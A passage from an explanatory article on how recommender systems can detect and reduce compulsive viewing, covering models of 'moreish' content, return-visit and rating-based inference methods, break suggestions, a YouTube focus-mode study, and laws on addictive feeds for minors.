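A platform could also ask people how much they had wanted to watch and compare this with how much they watched. In the model, the overrun averages p/(1 − p) items, so an average overrun of three items implies that p is 0.75. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against treating the smallest overrun as the goal. A user who stays away has no overrun, and if more valuable content is also more moreish, the best content for the user may cause some overrun.

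### Counting who comes back

In the basic model, System 1 can prolong a visit, but only System 2 can start one. The number of people who visit therefore provides information about utility that session length doesn't.

In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, users' outside options are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and q is 0.5. More moreish content is also more valuable, with v rising from 1 towards 1.7 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Each user visits if the total benefit of the content, 2v, is at least W times the average session length. Their formulas give these results:

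| Moreishness (p) | Session length among visitors | Share of users who visit | Items watched per user, including non-visitors | Average utility per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 100% | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 22% | 1.1 | 0.06 |

A platform that measured only its visitors would see their sessions grow from two items to five. It would miss the 78% of users who had stopped coming, with those who had the best alternatives leaving first. The platform would detect the problem later from total viewing than from the share of users who visit, because total viewing is still slightly higher at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.25, although users are already worse off.

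Real platforms may not know how many people could have visited, but they can compare how often existing users return under two versions of a feed. Return rates are imperfect evidence of satisfaction, because users who don't foresee that they will stay longer than they planned will keep returning to a feed that harms them, and people also open apps on impulse or because their friends are there.

### What breaks and autoplay reveal

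Some apps let users add break reminders to their feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues model a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span. It lets System 2 end the session without using up the user's appetite for content. Users who still want more will carry on, while those who are there only because of System 1 will probably leave. If many people leave right after a break, the content is probably moreish. Another warning sign is that more users switch on break reminders as engagement grows.

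Autoplay makes System 2 less likely to regain control. If a platform introduces autoplay and viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. If much of the traffic to some type of content comes from links that friends share in other apps, people may be watching things they wouldn't have sought out.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences depend on what the designer believes a feature does. Autoplay also saves effort for someone who wants the next episode, so a rise in viewing may partly reflect convenience.

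### Inferring utility from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a method that uses return visits to choose content. They assume that moreish content gives a user an urge to return that soon fades, while useful content gives her a longer-lasting reason to return.

Their model is a Hawkes process, a type of statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and aftershocks. The rate at which a user opens the app at a given moment is

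μ + the sum, over all past visits, of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is her base rate and s is the time since each past visit. α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of extra visits that a session directly triggers through System 1 and System 2, and β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. (This β is unrelated to present bias.) Both α₁ and α₂ depend on how well the session's content matches the user's impulsive and reflective tastes, which the method has to estimate.

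Suppose time is in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in most of Agarwal and colleagues' simulations. One session consists of clickbait that affects only System 1, and another of useful news that affects only System 2. Each triggers 0.4 extra visits on average. Immediately afterwards, the clickbait raises the visit rate by 1.6 a day and the news raises it by 0.4. A day later, the increases are 0.03 for the clickbait and 0.15 for the news. The platform can therefore tell the sessions apart by when the user returns, even though both lead to the same average number of extra visits.

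Agarwal and colleagues rely on the assumption that System 1's influence fades faster than System 2's. They prove that if the two speeds differ, and some technical conditions hold, a platform can infer both systems' tastes from enough data on visits. It can then rank items by how well they match System 2's reflective tastes alone.

They tested the method only on data simulated from their own model. It achieved the highest possible utility, whereas a recommender that combined both sets of tastes, as engagement does, lost almost half of that utility when the two sets conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same speed, the method could not estimate the tastes accurately.

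It also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would work only if those people also had similar tastes.

One technical condition is that a session's content must not depend on when the user visited before. Many real feeds probably break it, because they adapt to each visit.

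A more fundamental problem is that the method separates a fast effect from a slow one, but relies on an assumption to identify the slow one as utility. The effects of habit can also last. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people still used their phones less several weeks after payments for doing so had ended. If moreish content created a habit that kept someone coming back for months, the method could count the habit as evidence that she valued the content. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, and expect their method to give better guidance on average than engagement does, even if the model is only roughly right.

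They also warn against using the number of daily visitors as a goal in itself, because a platform could increase it by making sessions so moreish that users keep returning on impulse.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar and colleagues use a different clue, the gap between what people choose and how they rate it afterwards. The platform in their model tries to maximise the enrichment users get from whatever they end up doing, on or off the platform.

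For example, suppose she gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6 when she chooses. Her alternative might be a phone game, which scores 1 for enrichment and 8 for temptation, or revising for an exam, which scores 9 and 1. The table shows what she does and how much enrichment she gets.

| The platform recommends | If the alternative is the game | If the alternative is revision |
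|---|---|---|
| A documentary (enrichment 8, temptation 2) | Plays the game: 1 | Watches: 8 |
| A popular science show (6, 5) | Watches: 6 | Watches: 6 |
| A thriller (3, 9) | Watches: 3 | Watches: 3 |
| Nothing | Plays the game: 1 | Revises: 9 |

The documentary is the most enriching item, but it isn't tempting enough for the user to choose it over the game. The platform should recommend the science show if her alternative is the game, and nothing if her alternative is revision. If it considers both alternatives equally likely, it should recommend the science show, which gives her 6 on average.

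Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows everything except which alternative is available can choose the best item for each round without planning ahead. They also show that extra recommendations can do harm. If the platform added the thriller to a list containing the science show, the user would pick the thriller.

In practice, the platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. To do this, it assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it. Suppose the rating weights are 0.8 for enrichment and 0.2 for temptation. The documentary would then score 6.8 in ratings and 4.4 in choices, and only an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 fit both scores. If people used the same weights for rating and choosing, ratings would add no information.

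The platform also needs to know about alternatives it can't observe. Anwar and colleagues assume that the overall appeal of these alternatives follows a normal distribution, that surveys can reveal how enriching they are on average, and that an alternative's appeal is independent of how enriching it is. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, where enrichment is part of that appeal.

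In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their method gave users more enrichment than recommending by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone. When the alternatives were less enriching but more tempting than the platform's content, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because it at least kept people away from the alternatives.

Anwar and colleagues also used real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The site had no records of which recommended films users chose, so they reconstructed these choices from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone, fitted their model, and used it to simulate what users would do. Their method again performed best, but the simulation assumed that their model of user behaviour was correct.

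If ratings also reflect temptation, treating them as pure enrichment will favour tempting items. In the example, the platform would put the thriller's enrichment at 4.2 instead of 3, and the documentary's at 6.8 instead of 8. The method could also fail if the platform underestimated the value of what users would otherwise be doing, as a company that profits from viewing time might. It would then recommend tempting content to draw people away from activities it wrongly judged to be worse for them.

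Both methods address the difficulty that *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) is named after, which is that the goal depends on a mental state but the data record only behaviour. The paper gives the example of a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats. She keeps a few small bags of Doritos as a compromise with herself, and the pantry gradually replaces them with many large ones. More data would help it predict what she eats but wouldn't show what she wants. The problem extends beyond self-control. An audit of Facebook found that its news feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race or religion, although users said they valued those posts just as much. The paper recommends comparing more and less automatic behaviours, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end, and using small surveys to learn how behaviour relates to preferences.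 Even a rough answer can help, for example if the pantry treats eating Doritos as weaker evidence of what she wants than eating vegetables.

### Ranking by what people say they want

The most direct remedy is to rank content by what users say they want. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment on Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which people were more satisfied with political tweets selected by their stated preferences than with those selected by engagement. The tweets selected by stated preferences also caused fewer negative emotions and contained less antisocial content.

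The main difficulty with surveys is collecting enough data. Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than tracking behaviour, so platforms can't rely on them for every decision. Platforms can instead use a small survey to check which types of content engagement is a good guide for, and then use engagement only for those types.

Ranking single items by satisfaction could still miss overuse, because an excellent video can also make it very hard to stop watching. Suppose W is 1 and q is 0.5. A feed with a value of 3.5 per wanted item and a moreishness of 0.75 gives the user a utility of 2, while a feed with a value of 3 and a moreishness of 0.5 gives her 3. If users rated each item by its value, the first feed would score higher, but a survey about the whole session could reveal that the second leaves them better off.

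Satisfaction surveys work better for the tutorial problem. The man with the dripping tap would probably rate one clear video higher than each part of a padded series, so his ratings could lead the platform to show the shorter version.

### Suggesting breaks

A platform can use breaks as a remedy as well as a test. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, adding breaks to a feed changes its average p, q and v. Suppose a break takes as long as a video, has no value, never appeals to System 1 and uses up none of the user's appetite. The table shows what happens if one item in ten is a break, with W equal to 1 and breaks included in the session lengths.

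| Feed | Length and utility without breaks | Length and utility with breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Very moreish (p = 0.75, q = 0.5, v = 3) | 5.0 items, utility 1.0 | 4.3 items, utility 1.7 |
| Slightly moreish (p = 0.1, q = 0.5, v = 3) | 2.1 items, utility 3.9 | 2.3 items, utility 3.7 |
| Padded tutorials (p = 0, q = 0.8, v = 1.2) | 5.0 items, utility 1.0 | 5.6 items, utility 0.4 |

On all three feeds, the user still gets all the content she wants, but breaks make it take longer. On the very moreish feed, the shorter overrun more than makes up for this. On the other two, there is little or no overrun to prevent, so breaks only waste her time. The tutorial viewer's problem is that each video contains too little, which breaks can't change. A one-second reminder would do less harm on these two feeds, but it still wouldn't help.

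Breaks can even increase engagement. At p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and v = 3, the user stays away because a visit would leave her 5 worse off. If one item in five were a break, p would fall to 0.72, and a visit of about five items would be worth 0.9 to her. A platform that tested breaks only on current users might reject them because sessions got shorter, and miss that breaks could bring back people who had quit.

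Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, give another reason breaks might increase use. In their model, which doesn't have impulsive and reflective systems, watching uses up a person's interest, and breaks let it recover. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Good recommendations make someone use the app more often, but heavy use depletes the interest that drives it, as predators deplete their prey.

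Let b be the share of recommendations that the platform replaces with breaks. Let r be the rate at which use declines on its own, divided by the strength with which good recommendations increase it. In the long run, the rate of use settles at a level proportional to

(1/(1 − b)) × (1 − r/(1 − b))

or at zero if this is negative. The best share of breaks is 1 − 2r if r is below one half, and zero otherwise.

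| r | Use without breaks | Use with 20% breaks | Best share of breaks | Use at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 20% | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0% | 0.40 |

Breaks therefore increase use only among people whom the recommendations strongly draw in. Among everyone else, 20% breaks would reduce use by about a fifth.

To find the right share for each person, the platform would first try a few shares on small groups and train software to predict how each user would respond. Saig and Rosenfeld tested this with real film ratings from MovieLens but simulated how often people would return. Personalised breaks raised long-term engagement by 6% compared with no breaks. A simpler rule, which suggested a break whenever use passed a threshold, reduced engagement if the threshold was even slightly too low.

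These results show that a platform might not have to sacrifice engagement to offer breaks, but not that the breaks would make anyone better off. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that long-term engagement and well-being are closely connected, but their method would also count breaks as a success if they led someone who wanted to use an app less to use it more. They did not test the method on live users.

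### Letting users bind themselves

Users can also limit their own use of an app, like the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who set daily time limits. But a time limit applies to everything in the app, so it can block a programming lesson as well as the comedy videos that distract from it.

In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that 40% were trying to take more control over how they spent time there, while another 8% planned to start within a month. Of the 817 goals participants gave, 37% were to spend less time on YouTube and 5% were to spend more. About half concerned the type of content, such as watching more educational videos or fewer meaningless ones. The researchers estimate that the screen-time tools on most phones address only about 40% of these goals.

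Researchers built an Android app with two modes for watching YouTube videos. Focus Mode opened with a search box, hid recommendations unless the user turned them on, and had no autoplay or related videos. Explore Mode opened with endless recommendations and included autoplay and related videos. In the Switch Version, users could change modes whenever they liked.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, Focus Mode probably lowers moreishness and removes many of the thumbnails that could tempt System 1. But the switch is a weak commitment, because users can bring the recommendations back with a tap. A stricter tool would be harder to get around, but it might frustrate people so much that they stop using it. Lukoff and colleagues therefore asked whether people would use the switch to suit their needs or to undo their own good intentions.

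In a field experiment, 46 people who wanted to change their YouTube use spent a week with each of three versions of an app: Focus only, Explore only, and Switch. The app regularly prompted them to rate their sense of control, satisfaction, and how well their use fitted their goals. The Switch version generally improved all three. Participants liked being able to start with a search and explore from there, instead of landing on a page of recommendations unrelated to why they had opened the app.

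The experiment mainly measured ratings rather than viewing time, so it is better evidence about how people feel than about how much they watch. The comparison with Explore also favours the switch, because Lukoff and colleagues made Explore deliberately distracting, such as by adding the word "viral" to every search. However, Explore's recommendations weren't personalised, so they may have been less tempting than YouTube's own. People might find it harder to stay in Focus Mode if the real feed were one tap away.

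Platforms can offer such modes more easily than outsiders can. YouTube gave the researchers a daily quota that covered only about 100 searches and did not respond when they asked for more. The researchers had to pay for another Google service to make their app work.

A focus mode suits people who arrive with a purpose. It would do little for someone who opens an app to relax and wants recommendations but not two hours of them. A break or a time limit would suit her better. The tutorial viewer already searches for what he wants, so he needs better search results.

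### How the law treats addictive feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from the design of their services, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. The Act also bans interfaces that manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free decisions. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

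California and New York passed narrower laws in 2024, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act and the SAFE for Kids Act respectively. Both restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. They define such feeds mainly by whether the platform uses information about the user to select content, not by how moreish the content is. A personalised feed of calculus tutorials could therefore count as addictive, while an endless feed of gripping clips that was the same for everyone might not.

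Lawsuits have also led to changes. Hutchinson's article *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* reports that Instagram introduced the opt-out in December 2026 as the first part of Meta's settlement over social media harms.
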